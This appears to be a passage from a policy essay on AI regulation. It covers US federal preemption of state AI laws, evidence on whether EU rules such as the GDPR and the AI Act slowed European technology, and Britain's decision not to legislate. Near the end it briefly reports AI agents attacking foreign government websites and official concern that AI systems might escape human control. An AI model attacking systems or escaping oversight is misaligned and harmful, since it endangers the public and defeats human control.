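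Bria, a startup that makes image-generating AI, also defended state laws. It submitted a statement saying that a moratorium would create "a giant vacuum" and remove rules that helped young companies raise money and win customers' trust. Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, made a similar argument from the history of the internet, saying that state privacy and security laws had made people willing to give Amazon their credit card numbers. One company may not be representative of startups in general, and Frazier cited research on how much small firms spend on lawyers each time privacy rules change. Still, Bria's statement weakens the claim that all young companies wanted to stop states from regulating AI.

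### The executive order of December 2025

Republican leaders next tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill, but dropped the effort in early December for lack of support. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.

A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the order worked indirectly. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also directed White House advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would override state laws conflicting with the administration's policy.

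The order said that the patchwork of state laws was especially hard on startups, that some of these laws reached beyond state borders, and that some pushed ideological bias into AI models, citing Colorado's as the example. It also described AI as a race against America's adversaries, but it did not mention Europe. If the administration had thought the comparison with Europe important to its legal case, the order would have been a natural place to make it, but a court deciding whether Colorado may regulate a company in Texas has no reason to consider whether the law resembles the EU's.

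State officials of both parties disputed the president's power to do this. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, a Republican, said shortly before the signing that an executive order could not preempt a state legislature. The child-safety groups had more success. Under the order, the advisers drafting the bill were not to propose overriding state laws that protect children. The original moratorium had no such exception.

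### The 2026 draft and the midterms

In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan, who had argued on opposite sides thirteen months earlier, released a draft bill together. It would preempt state AI laws for three years and impose duties concerning catastrophic risk.

Obernolte and Trahan had each moved towards the other. Obernolte had said in 2025 that he didn't really want ten years, and three was much closer to what he had described. Trahan had objected that Republicans were removing protections without replacing them, and the new duties partly met that objection. For safety advocates, such a trade makes sense only if the federal duties are at least as strong as the state laws they displace and Congress can be trusted to act again before the three years run out. Child-safety groups had less to gain, since a duty to prevent catastrophes does not address a chatbot that encourages a teenager to harm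 himself.

The draft also made the European comparison harder to use. A single law that displaces local rules and imposes duties concerning catastrophic risk is closer in outline to the AI Act's chapter on the most capable models than the moratorium was. It is unclear whether any prominent critic attacked the draft's safety duties as European. Supporters of preemption would have found that charge awkward to make, because the duties were among the concessions meant to win Democratic votes for it.

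Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections of November 2026. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. The AI policy publication Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly, groups favouring safety rules had done well, and strong federal legislation had become much more likely.

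Trump can still veto whatever Congress passes, and Democrats are very unlikely to give him preemption without substantial federal rules in return. The most plausible route to a national law is therefore some version of the bargain that Obernolte and Trahan sketched. Meanwhile, states are going ahead with their own AI laws. Colorado's replacement law takes effect on 1 January 2027, two days before the new Congress begins.

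## Does Europe's economic record support the warning?

Senator Ted Cruz gave the fullest version of the economic argument when he opened the Senate's AI hearing in May 2025. According to the official record, *Winning the AI Race* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025), he said that the American and European economies were "virtually identical in size" in 1993 and that America's was now more than 50% larger. He attributed nearly all of the difference to technology and shale oil and gas. He added that EU firms attracted only 6% of global funding for AI startups, and blamed European regulation for this weak record.

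Cruz's numbers are close to the published ones. The causal claim is much harder to support.

### The two economies since 1993

According to World Bank figures compiled by StatisticsTimes (2026), American output in 1993 was $6.86 trillion and the EU's was $6.75 trillion, a ratio of 1.02. In 2024 the totals were $28.75 trillion and $19.50 trillion, a ratio of 1.47. For 2025, Trading Economics gives $30.77 trillion for the United States and $21.24 trillion for the EU, a ratio of 1.45. The World Bank series appears to cover today's 27 EU members, without Britain, in every year. The EU had only twelve members in 1993, but the series' figures per head imply a population of about 424 million that year.

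These ratios convert euros into dollars at market exchange rates, so they change whenever the currencies do. On this measure, the EU's economy was 13% larger than America's in 1992 and 9% larger in 1995. America's was 41% larger in 2000, and the EU's was 11% larger again in 2008. These swings are too large and too fast to reflect changes in production alone.

Economists usually compare the size of economies at purchasing-power parity (PPP), which values the same goods at the same prices in both places.

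| American lead over the EU's 27 members | 1993 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total output, market exchange rates | 2% | 47% |
| Total output, PPP | 0% | 4% |
| Output per head, market exchange rates | 66% | 95% |
| Output per head, PPP | 63% | 37% |

Adjusted for price differences, the EU and US economies are still almost the same size, and the average European has gained ground on the average American. The Centre for European Reform, a think tank, reached a similar conclusion about recent years. It found that EU and US prices were similar in 2010 but that American prices were 47% higher by 2022, mainly because the dollar had risen.

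PPP figures also have a limitation, because they are better for comparing incomes in a given year than for measuring growth. Compounding the annual growth rates in the World Bank data gives real growth from 1993 to 2024 of about 118% in the United States and 69% in the EU. But the American population grew by 31% over that period, against 6% in the EU, so output per head rose by about 67% in the United States and 59% in the EU, a small difference for three decades.

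The EU average includes formerly communist countries that were catching up from a low base. The blogger drthad notes in *Complicated truth about European economic stagnation and living standards* that eastern Europe gained strongly on the United States, while the record of western and southern Europe depends on the measure. Cruz probably had countries like France and Germany in mind, and their growth looks weaker than the EU average.

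American output has grown much faster than Europe's without the American economy becoming much larger relative to Europe's at PPP. The economist Paul Krugman explained how this can happen in *Europe v America*, using an imaginary example. America and Europe have 100 workers each. Half of America's workers make technology, while all of Europe's make other things. The American technology workers then double their output, and the price of technology halves. American output has grown by 50% at the old prices, but at the new prices it has not grown relative to Europe's, because customers everywhere have received the gain as cheaper technology.

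Philippe Aghion, Bergeaud and Garicano, in *The Mismeasurement of Europe's Productivity*, objected that a series of current PPP figures is useless for measuring productivity growth. Krugman, in *Europe Versus America*, answered that the alternative can make Dutch workers in 2000 look far more productive than Americans only because of prices from two decades later. His critics' measure is better for judging whether Europe missed out on new technology, since doubling computer output is a real achievement even if the price halves. Krugman's is better for judging whether Europeans have become poorer relative to Americans, and they mostly haven't.

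### Technology and shale

The best European evidence for Cruz's explanation comes from *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), which Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote for the European Commission. Draghi found that European productivity rose from 22% of the American level in 1945 to 95% in 1995, then fell back below 80%. He called digital technology the key driver of the gap. Excluding the main technology industries, productivity grew by 0.8% a year in the United States and 0.6% in ten EU countries between 2000 and 2019, and he thought the difference would be close to zero if all 27 members were included.

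Shale gas is weaker support for an argument about regulation. Draghi reported that European companies paid four to five times as much for natural gas as American ones, partly because Europe had lost its Russian pipeline supply. Cheap energy helps American industry and will help its data centres. But America's shale boom depended on geology and on landowners' rights to the minerals under their property. Lighter rules on software could not have closed whatever part of the gap shale explains.

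### Where the 6% comes from

Cruz cited an "EU Commission report" for the claim that EU companies receive 6% of global funding for AI startups, and said the report "directly blames this yawning chasm" on regulation. The figure matches the one in Draghi's report, which lists 61% for American companies, 17% for Chinese companies and 6% for EU companies. Draghi's report has no source note for the figure.

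Draghi uses the 6% figure to illustrate a different argument from the one Cruz described. He argues that Europe's single market remains fragmented in the areas that matter to innovative companies, so a startup expanding in Europe has weaker growth prospects than one expanding in America, and needs less money. In another passage, which heise online's *Draghi competition report* summarises, he cites the same figure when he complains that EU capital markets fail to meet the funding needs of AI companies.

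Draghi severely criticized regulation in the next paragraph. He counted around 100 EU laws aimed at technology and over 270 regulators active in digital networks. He cited the AI Act's extra duties for models above a computing threshold as an example of the EU's precautionary approach, and warned that young companies might choose not to operate in the EU. Cruz was right that Draghi blamed regulation for holding back European technology, but wrong to present regulation as Draghi's direct explanation of the 6%.

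The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* found that EU firms again received 6% of the world's venture capital for AI in 2025, or $15.8 billion. American firms received 75%, or $194 billion. That is twelve times the EU amount, compared with the ten times that Cruz mentioned. China and Britain received about 5% each.

A few enormous deals heavily influence these shares. The five largest in 2025 made up about a quarter of the world total. The OECD also warns that venture capital is only one kind of investment, and cites experimental research suggesting that companies and governments in the EU may have put as much as €294 billion into AI-related assets in 2023. *European AI Report 2026* (2026), from the Dutch technology investor Prosus, puts venture funding for European AI companies at a record $21.8 billion in 2025, 58% more than in 2024. The AI Act evidently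 did not stop investors from spending more in Europe, although funding might have risen faster without it.

After the hearing, the App Association (ACT), an American trade group, compared private AI investment over a longer period. It cited $486 billion in the United States over ten years and $75 billion in the EU and Britain combined, and blamed the difference on the GDPR, the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act. The AI Act entered into force less than a year before the end of that period, so it can explain very little of the difference.

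### What happened before the AI Act

Draghi traced the divergence in productivity to the mid-1990s, when Europe failed to take advantage of the internet. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, Cruz claimed at two conferences after introducing his SANDBOX Act that Europe had answered the early internet with a "heavy-handed prior approval regulatory approach", which "killed the tech industry".

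European law of the time does not fit this description well. The EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 prohibited member states from requiring prior authorisation for online services. It also limited the liability of companies that host other people's content, as American law had done four years earlier. Europe had a stricter data protection law from 1995, and its labour and company laws may have slowed startups. But the rules that Americans now complain about most came later. The GDPR took effect in 2018, when Google was almost twenty years old, and the Digital Markets Act followed in the 2020s.

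Those later laws could still have widened an existing gap. Because the AI Act is so new, the best evidence on how European digital regulation affects companies comes from the GDPR.

### What the GDPR studies found

Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture deals in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect, in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018). Their method assumes that deals in both places would have followed parallel trends without the law. They estimated that, relative to the United States, the law reduced the number of weekly deals in the EU by 17.6% and the amount raised in an average deal by 39.6%.

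These are large effects, but the study covered only the first months of the law, when investors were most uncertain about how regulators would apply it. The comparison may also exaggerate the loss. If an investor moved $10 million from a German startup to an American one, the gap between the two groups would grow by $20 million, even though the German startup lost only $10 million.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared after the GDPR, and the number of new apps fell by half. Using a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to make them, the researchers estimated that the law would eventually reduce app use, and the value that consumers get from apps, by about a third. Because the store is global,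 they had no market unaffected by the law to use as a comparison, so other changes at the same time, including Google's own removal of low-quality apps, could account for some of the fall.

Privacy rules may also favour large companies. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the outside services, such as advertising and analytics, used by more than 27,000 websites. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), they found that websites used 15% fewer of these services for EU visitors one week after the GDPR took effect. Google and Facebook lost less than their smaller rivals, and market concentration rose by 17%. Most of these changes had faded by the end of 2018, but the effect lasted in advertising.

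The most useful longer-term study for AI is probably *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), by Mert Demirer and colleagues, because it examined how much data companies kept and processed. Two years after the GDPR, European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than comparable American firms. The researchers estimated that the law had raised the cost of data by 20% on average. Draghi repeated a 20% figure in a September 2025 speech, according to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*.

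The studies support the American warning more than its critics sometimes admit. Strict rules that apply to nearly every company can reduce investment, discourage new products and help the largest firms. None of the studies estimates the full value of the privacy that people gained, so they cannot settle whether the GDPR did more good than harm. They also do not show that it caused the transatlantic gap in technology, most of which existed before the law took effect in 2018.

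American writers have often been too quick to apply these findings to AI safety. In the Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI*, the economist Sebastien Laye cited unnamed GDPR studies on app entry and market concentration, then warned states against "Brussels-style stagnation". Yet he also wanted the few companies that train the largest models to publish safety protocols and report critical incidents promptly. These positions are consistent because the GDPR, unlike the rules he wanted, applies even to a small shop with a mailing list. The studies are much better evidence against a bill like Colorado's 2024 law than against a safety proposal.

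### Bradford's explanation and Draghi's

Anu Bradford, the legal scholar who introduced the term Brussels effect, argued in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that Europe's weakness has other causes, starting with the difficulty of growing across borders. An American startup can sell to the whole country in one language and under mostly similar rules, while a European one must deal with many languages and 27 national systems of tax, company and consumer law. Europe's capital markets are also fragmented, and its companies rely more on banks, which seldom lend to a young business with no profits or property. Investors have less reason to fund a company they expect to stay small, so the two problems reinforce each other.

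Bradford also blamed Europe's harsh bankruptcy laws. A founder whose company fails in the United States can usually clear the debts and start again fairly soon, but in many European countries failure has traditionally brought years of debt and a damaged reputation. Finally, she argued that the United States has attracted far more of the world's talented engineers and founders. Prosus estimates that about half of America's AI talent came from abroad, much of it from Europe.

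Much of this agrees with Draghi. He reported that the EU raises only 5% of the world's venture capital, against 52% in the United States. Of 147 startups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that reached a $1 billion valuation, 40 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. He also blamed a shortage of top research universities, weak links between researchers and business, and public research spending scattered across national budgets.

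Bradford thought Europe could keep its digital laws and fix its other problems, while Draghi treated regulation as a serious problem in its own right. He complained partly that companies face 27 different versions of the rules, a problem that a uniform European law could reduce. But he also thought some common EU rules were too strict, and proposed exempting small companies from rules that only large companies can manage.

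The economist David Evans was less convinced by explanations like Bradford's. PYMNTS's *Draghi Report Says EU Faces 'Existential' Competitive Challenge for Tech Investment* reports his view that fragmented markets and scarce venture capital cannot account for a failure so deep and long-lasting. He also blamed too much emphasis on regulation, a culture that avoids risk and a lack of successful technology hubs. Raghuram Rajan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, also criticised early regulation, which he thought burdened young companies before anyone knew what a technology could do. But in Chicago Booth Review's *AI Doesn't Need One-Size-Fits-All Regulation* he said that Europe does "too much, too soon" and the United States "too little, too late".

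Britain offers a rough test of the warning because it kept the GDPR almost unchanged when it left the EU. In 2025 its AI companies raised $13.8 billion, nearly as much as all those in the EU, which has more than six times as many people. Three deals made up about half of the British total, so another year could look different. Still, the figures suggest that a country can have European privacy law and attract a good deal of AI investment if it also has investors like London's, leading universities and the English language. The AI Act does not apply within Britain, which could be part of its advantage, although it does apply to British companies that sell in the EU.

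Regulation probably contributes to Europe's lag, most plausibly by imposing fixed costs that large American companies can afford and small European ones can't. But the evidence does not support calling it the main cause. The United States also has a huge market, deep capital markets and most of the leading AI developers, so a rule that did real damage in Europe might do less there.

### What the AI Act might cost

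The most often quoted estimate of the AI Act's cost comes from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes strict technology regulation. In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), it predicted that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. The European Commission had expected a total cost of €100 million to €500 million by 2025.

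Both used a study that the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) and others had carried out for the Commission, which was the source of the 17% figure that Dean Ball later cited against the state bills. In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), CEPS researchers objected that the Center for Data Innovation had applied this figure, an upper limit for certain high-risk systems, to AI spending in general.

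If high-risk systems accounted for 5 to 15% of AI spending, the same as their expected share of AI applications, even the full 17% would add only 0.9 to 2.6% to Europe's total spending on AI.

The two sides' cost estimates were much closer for a single small company. The Center for Data Innovation said that a business with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 for a high-risk system and lose 40% of its profit. The study for the Commission estimated that a quality-management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. The higher setup cost plus a year of maintenance comes to roughly €400,000. CEPS was right that many companies already have such a system and that most AI products aren't high-risk, but this is little help to a startup whose only product is high-risk.

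CEPS therefore has the better estimate for the economy as a whole, but all these estimates are out of date because they are based on the 2021 draft, before legislators added duties for general-purpose models. They also exclude the cost of uncertainty, such as legal fees for finding out whether a product counts as high-risk.

Silicon Continent, a blog co-written by the economist Luis Garicano, gives an example of a loss that such estimates miss. An American entrepreneur was building software that adapts lessons to what each child has not yet understood, but said he would not enter the European market because his product would soon be illegal there. The Act classes this kind of software as high-risk but does not ban it, though it does ban the use of AI to read pupils' emotions in schools. Even so, European schools lose a product when its founder stays away because he misunderstands a complicated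 law.

### Which laws delayed which products

Americans often cite delayed launches as proof of what European AI regulation does. The delays were real, but other laws were usually responsible.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Law involved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google's Bard chatbot | Postponed in June 2023 after questions from Ireland's privacy regulator; launched in July | GDPR |
| Meta's social network Threads | Launched in December 2023, five months after the United States | Digital Markets Act |
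| Meta's Llama models that handle images | Withheld from 2024 | Mainly the GDPR |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Launched in spring 2025, about five months after the United States | Digital Markets Act, according to Apple |
| ChatGPT's advanced voice mode | Launched in October 2024, about a month after the United States | OpenAI named no particular law |
| Live translation on Apple's AirPods | Launched in December 2025, about three months after the United States | Digital Markets Act, according to Apple |

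Of these cases, people most often connected the voice mode with the AI Act, because the Act restricts software that detects emotions. But that ban covers only workplaces and schools, and it took effect only in February 2025, months after OpenAI had released the feature in Europe.

Companies also have reasons to blame delays on a law they dislike. Apple was fighting the Digital Markets Act, which requires it to open parts of its system to competitors. It could perhaps have launched some features sooner by accepting the rules. European customers still had to wait, and someone who objects to EU technology regulation as a whole can fairly count those months of delay against it.

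### What the postponement concedes

The EU conceded that companies could not reasonably comply on the original dates when it postponed the Act's high-risk rules. A company can hardly prepare for an assessment while the standard is unfinished and no assessor has been appointed. Euronews (2026) reported in January that some member states still lacked fully working enforcement bodies, though Italy, Spain, Denmark and Ireland were making better progress.

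European politicians had been asking for more time since at least mid-2025. According to CEPA, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called the rules "confusing" without common standards, and a Czech deputy minister said companies needed more time. Spain's digital minister wanted to align the timelines without pausing them. But Margrethe Vestager, who had overseen the Act's negotiation for the Commission, warned that reopening it so early would damage public trust.

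Draghi wanted more than a new timetable. In his September 2025 speech, he proposed suspending the high-risk phase "until we better understand its drawbacks", and judging models by their real capabilities and demonstrated risks. Gabriele Mazzini, the main author of the Commission's draft, told a Swiss newspaper that the EU should stop the Act or change it substantially. He said the rush after ChatGPT had led to badly made rules on general-purpose models, and he now doubted whether governments should regulate AI technology at all.

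Mazzini's criticism is the most damaging to the case for copying the Act, because he had inside knowledge of the law and also objected to its rules for the largest models. The EU did not adopt his view. CEPA had thought the duties for general-purpose models would most likely be delayed by 12 to 24 months along with the high-risk rules, but the general-purpose duties took effect on schedule in August 2025.

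In the United States, the debate over a delay became part of the argument about American policy. CEPA asked in 2025 whether Europe's second thoughts were "the Washington effect", a response to the Trump administration's lighter approach. Fear of falling behind the United States played a part, but so did practical problems that would have existed regardless of American policy. CEPA also warned that a delay without visible progress on standards and regulators would look like a concession to industry.

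American opponents of bills regulating high-risk AI can therefore cite the postponement as good evidence that such rules are difficult to put into practice. It does not show that the rules caused economic damage, because they did not yet apply. It also gives very little support to opponents of safety proposals, because the EU did not delay the part of the Act that those proposals most resemble.

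## Britain's decision not to follow the EU

Britain has never passed a general AI law. It left the EU in January 2020, about fifteen months before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. In 2023, Conservative ministers decided to rely on existing regulators. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but the government had not introduced a bill to create them by 6 December 2026, when the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected the idea on television. The wish to differ from the EU helped shape this policy, though by 2026 ministers seemed much more worried about losing access to American models.

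### Divergence as an aim in itself

Supporters of Brexit had promised that Britain would gain from writing its own rules, so the Conservative governments that followed needed examples of such gains. Boris Johnson's government had decided to diverge from the EU before it knew what it wanted to change. In February 2022 Johnson appointed Jacob Rees-Mogg as minister for "Brexit opportunities", and Rees-Mogg asked readers of The Sun, a tabloid newspaper, to send him EU regulations that he could abolish.

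Diverging from EU rules was often expensive, because British companies had already adapted to the rules Britain inherited and many still sold to the EU. Britain kept the GDPR partly because the EU lets personal data flow freely only to countries whose protections it considers adequate.

AI was an easier case. Britain had left the EU before the AI Act existed, so it had no European AI law to repeal, and ministers could diverge from Brussels by not legislating.

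### The 2023 white paper

In March 2023, Michelle Donelan, the science and technology secretary, set out the Conservative government's approach in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). The paper listed five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way for people to challenge decisions. Existing regulators would apply them within their own fields. For example, the financial regulator would consider how banks used AI, and the communications regulator would do the same for broadcasters and online platforms. A team inside government would monitor risks and look for gaps in regulation.

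The principles had no legal force of their own. Ministers expected to later require regulators to "have due regard" to them, but said they would drop this plan if the voluntary approach worked.

Donelan presented the policy as a benefit of Brexit. She wrote in the foreword that, having left the EU, Britain was "free to establish a regulatory approach" that would make it "an AI superpower". She warned that a "heavy-handed and rigid approach" could stifle innovation, and in the main text the government promised to avoid "cumbersome rules applying to all AI technologies".

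Neither passage names the AI Act, but most readers would have taken both as references to Brussels. The second is wrong as a description of the Act, which has tiers of risk. The white paper also proposed to regulate the use of AI "rather than the technology itself", which had been the starting point of the Commission's draft. The larger difference was that the EU planned new legal duties with fines, while Britain asked its regulators to use their existing powers.

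The white paper also contained some evidence against doing nothing. It called existing British law "a complex patchwork" and reported industry complaints that the lack of economy-wide rules created uncertainty and could itself "stifle innovation". American companies soon made the same complaint about state laws. Ministers also promised that British rules would be compatible with those of other countries, because exporters would otherwise suffer.

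Prime Minister Rishi Sunak gave a different reason for waiting, one that did not depend on Britain's having belonged to the EU. In October 2023, a week before the Bletchley Park summit, he warned that AI might make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons. But he said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", because governments could not write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. He set up the AI Safety Institute to study the models first.

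### Lord Holmes's bill

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, thought Britain already understood AI well enough to regulate it. In November 2023 he introduced the Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill as a private member's bill, which is proposed by an individual member of Parliament and seldom becomes law without the government's help.

The bill would have put the white paper's principles into law. "If they are good enough to be in the White Paper," Holmes said, "we should commit to them". The bill would also have created an AI Authority to check whether existing regulators could deal with AI and to find the gaps between them. Businesses that developed or used AI would have had to appoint a responsible officer, label their AI products, and report any third-party data or copyrighted work they used in training. Ministers could have added offences and fines later.

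In the Lords debate of 22 March 2024, Holmes and his supporters took care to distinguish the bill from the AI Act (Parallel Parliament, *All 4 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 22nd Mar 2024*, 2024). Holmes said that Britain need not fear the "first mover spotlight" because the EU had taken it "with its Act, in all its 892 pages". He thought Britain's common law, which develops through court decisions, would allow something more adaptable. He also denied wanting a "huge, cumbersome regulator".

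Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a former head of the judiciary in England and Wales, went further. He argued that if Britain had fair standards and a way to enforce them, "we do not need the elaborate mechanism of the EU". He sympathised with companies that dreaded regulation, because he thought most modern regulation was unworkably complex, and suggested that industry might regulate itself under independent supervision. Lord Kirkhope, who had helped write the GDPR, was the most favourable to the EU's approach. He wanted to study what worked in the AI Act and then find a path that was "distinctly British, yet globally resonant".

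The distinction was mostly fair. Holmes's bill had nine clauses, no list of high-risk systems, no conformity assessments and no special tests for the largest models. But its duty to appoint an AI officer would have covered many companies whose use of AI the European law hardly touches. Holmes said that the role could be part-time and that every duty had to be proportionate. Viscount Camrose, the minister who replied, objected that for most AI the burden of appointing an officer could soon outweigh the risk.

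Baroness Stowell, a Conservative who chaired the Lords committee on communications and digital policy, gave the debate's clearest warning about Europe when she told ministers not to "follow the Europeans and rush to develop overly specific legislation". She also opposed a new AI authority. Her committee had just recommended, in a report on large language models, that Britain develop its own approach rather than copy the EU, the United States or China. She mainly feared that badly designed rules would protect the largest technology companies from competition. She still wanted "proper safety tests for the riskiest models" and a new law on copyright.

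Camrose himself did not criticise the EU. He said Britain would work with the Americans and the Europeans, and "both influence and learn" from what other countries did. He objected to legislating too soon, because the laws might be ineffective or quickly go out of date. A month earlier, the government had accepted that AI would "ultimately require legislative action in every country", a line that another Conservative, Lord Young of Cookham, read out during the debate.

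The Lords passed the bill on 10 May 2024. According to Parallel Parliament's *Third Reading* (2024), Camrose praised a "brilliant debate" and then gave an update on the government's own plans. The timeline in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* shows that the bill never reached the Commons. The bill lapsed because Sunak called a general election later that month, and Holmes reintroduced it in March 2025 without government support.

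### Labour's promise

Baroness Twycross told the March debate that "a Labour Government would act decisively and not delay", and would require safety reports from the companies developing frontier AI. As a minister, she later defended Britain's refusal to sign the Paris declaration.

Labour's manifesto that June promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". This was a safety proposal in the sense used here, and much narrower than either the AI Act or Holmes's bill. Labour won the election, but its first King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's planned laws, said only that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, called this wording "somewhat more tentative".

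In January 2025 the government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the technology investor Matt Clifford had written for it. Most of its fifty recommendations aimed at growth through more computing power, special zones for data centres, and wider use of AI in public services. Clifford regarded Britain's approach to regulation as an advantage over stricter jurisdictions and advised ministers to preserve it. On copyright, however, he thought Britain was falling behind the EU, which lets AI developers copy published works for training unless the owner opts out. He wanted British rules to be at least as competitive.

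Keir Starmer, then prime minister, said at the launch that Britain now controlled its own regulation, would go its own way, and would test and understand AI before regulating it. He had campaigned against Brexit, but his argument was close to Donelan's and closer still to Sunak's.

The bill was then delayed repeatedly. In February 2025 The Guardian reported that Labour had meant to publish it before Christmas 2024 and that it would not appear before the summer. In June the newspaper reported that the government now planned a broader bill, covering copyright as well as safety, for the next session of Parliament. The King's Speech that opened that session on 13 May 2026 included no AI bill. It did include a Regulating for Growth Bill, which would relax some safeguards for companies testing AI tools in controlled trials. *UK legislative plan keeps AI focus on growth* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports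 that trade bodies liked the idea but complained that the rules were still unclear to businesses.

### The pressure to legislate in autumn 2026

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026 and spread responsibility for technology policy across several departments, as the journalist James Ball (2026) described in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*. Burnham also gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in the Cabinet.

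Calls for a law grew that autumn, after a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic and reports emerged that AI agents had attacked government websites abroad. Some peers wanted emergency powers, including an AI "kill switch" (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*).

Narayan first answered that Britain already had the law it needed. He said at the Labour Party conference that copyright made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, so he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". But in Breese (2026), *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, John Buyers of the law firm CMS said the minister was "overstating the position". A developer that trains on unlicensed work risks a lawsuit from the owners, but this is generally a civil matter, and a developer with enough licences can train lawfully. Copyright also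 does little about dangerous models trained abroad. Getty Images, a photograph agency, dropped the training part of its British case against the developer Stability AI after accepting that it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

A few days later, Narayan sounded more willing to act. In a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he promised a "British approach" and said, "We will legislate wherever necessary." His historical example was the factory inspectorate of 1833. Earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state had nobody to enforce them. The same day, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would consider using an existing cybersecurity bill to deal with AI. They were interested in reports of serious incidents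 and near misses, and in the risk that AI systems might escape human control.

The government tabled an amendment to that bill on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with details to follow in regulations after consultation. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) thought it went much further. If a power company used an AI model, she wrote, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier wherever it was based. Ministers could then inspect the developer, require it to test its models and penalise it for refusing.

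| British proposal | Who it would cover | Main duties | Closest part of the AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holmes's bill, 2023 | Businesses that develop or use AI | A responsible officer, labels, reports on training data | Transparency rules, and the training-data summary for general-purpose models |
| Labour's manifesto, 2024 | A "handful" of developers | Not specified, beyond earlier talk of safety reports | Duties for models with systemic risk |
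| Cybersecurity amendment, 2026 (Smith's reading) | AI suppliers to essential services, including foreign ones | Inspection and testing when ministers require it | Partly the duties for models with systemic risk |

In December, Reynolds ruled out anything broader. He told the BBC that a law might mean Britain "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, 2026). He also opposed a legal duty to have models independently tested before release, and said that no country could pass such a law alone. He defended leaving AI to each sector's regulators, which was Donelan's policy in 2023 (EconoTimes, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*, 2026).

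His position is hard to reconcile with the October amendment if Smith read it correctly. But ministers don't have to use the power, and they could apply the amendment quite narrowly because the details depend on later regulations.

### Why the AI bill never came

Fear of resembling the EU is the explanation with the weakest evidence. Clifford and Starmer both compared Britain favourably with more regulated places, and Jones observed that Labour had avoided taking inspiration from the AI Act. But a bill covering a handful of developers would have looked very little like the Act's high-risk rules, and ministers could have said so, as Holmes's supporters did. Labour also did not generally avoid association with the EU. The King's Speech that left out the AI bill included a European Partnership Bill, on closer alignment with the EU, under the heading "Putting Britain at the heart of Europe".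 The comparison with Europe probably affected what kind of bill Labour was willing to consider more than whether it introduced one.

Much better evidence supports the explanation that Britain wanted to stay close to Washington. The Guardian's sources said in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill partly to align themselves with the new Trump administration. That month, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, dropping "safety", a word the administration disliked. According to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), American officials asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic sometime before October 2026 not to share unreleased models with the institute, but later withdrew the request.

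That episode shows how much the institute depends on American goodwill. It has no legal right to test a model before release, so it needs developers to agree and Washington not to object. Constantin cites a Guardian report that British officials fear the institute could lose this access if Britain creates a new regulator. It is unclear whether anyone in Washington or at the companies has threatened to withhold models over a British law.

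The dependence also predates Trump's second term. In the March 2024 debate, Lord Fairfax, a Conservative who wanted a regulator, said some people suspected that ministers did not want to "jeopardise relations with leading tech companies" while the institute was gaining access to their models. Joe Biden was still president, so those ministers had more reason to worry about the companies than about the White House.

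Reynolds's warning about losing the models altogether seems overstated. The AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and those developers still sell in Europe. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU compared with the United States, and 7% in Britain. Britain had no AI law, so its 7% must be due to data protection rules or the companies' own plans. The AI Act probably accounts for no more than the four-point difference, and other European laws may account for part of that.

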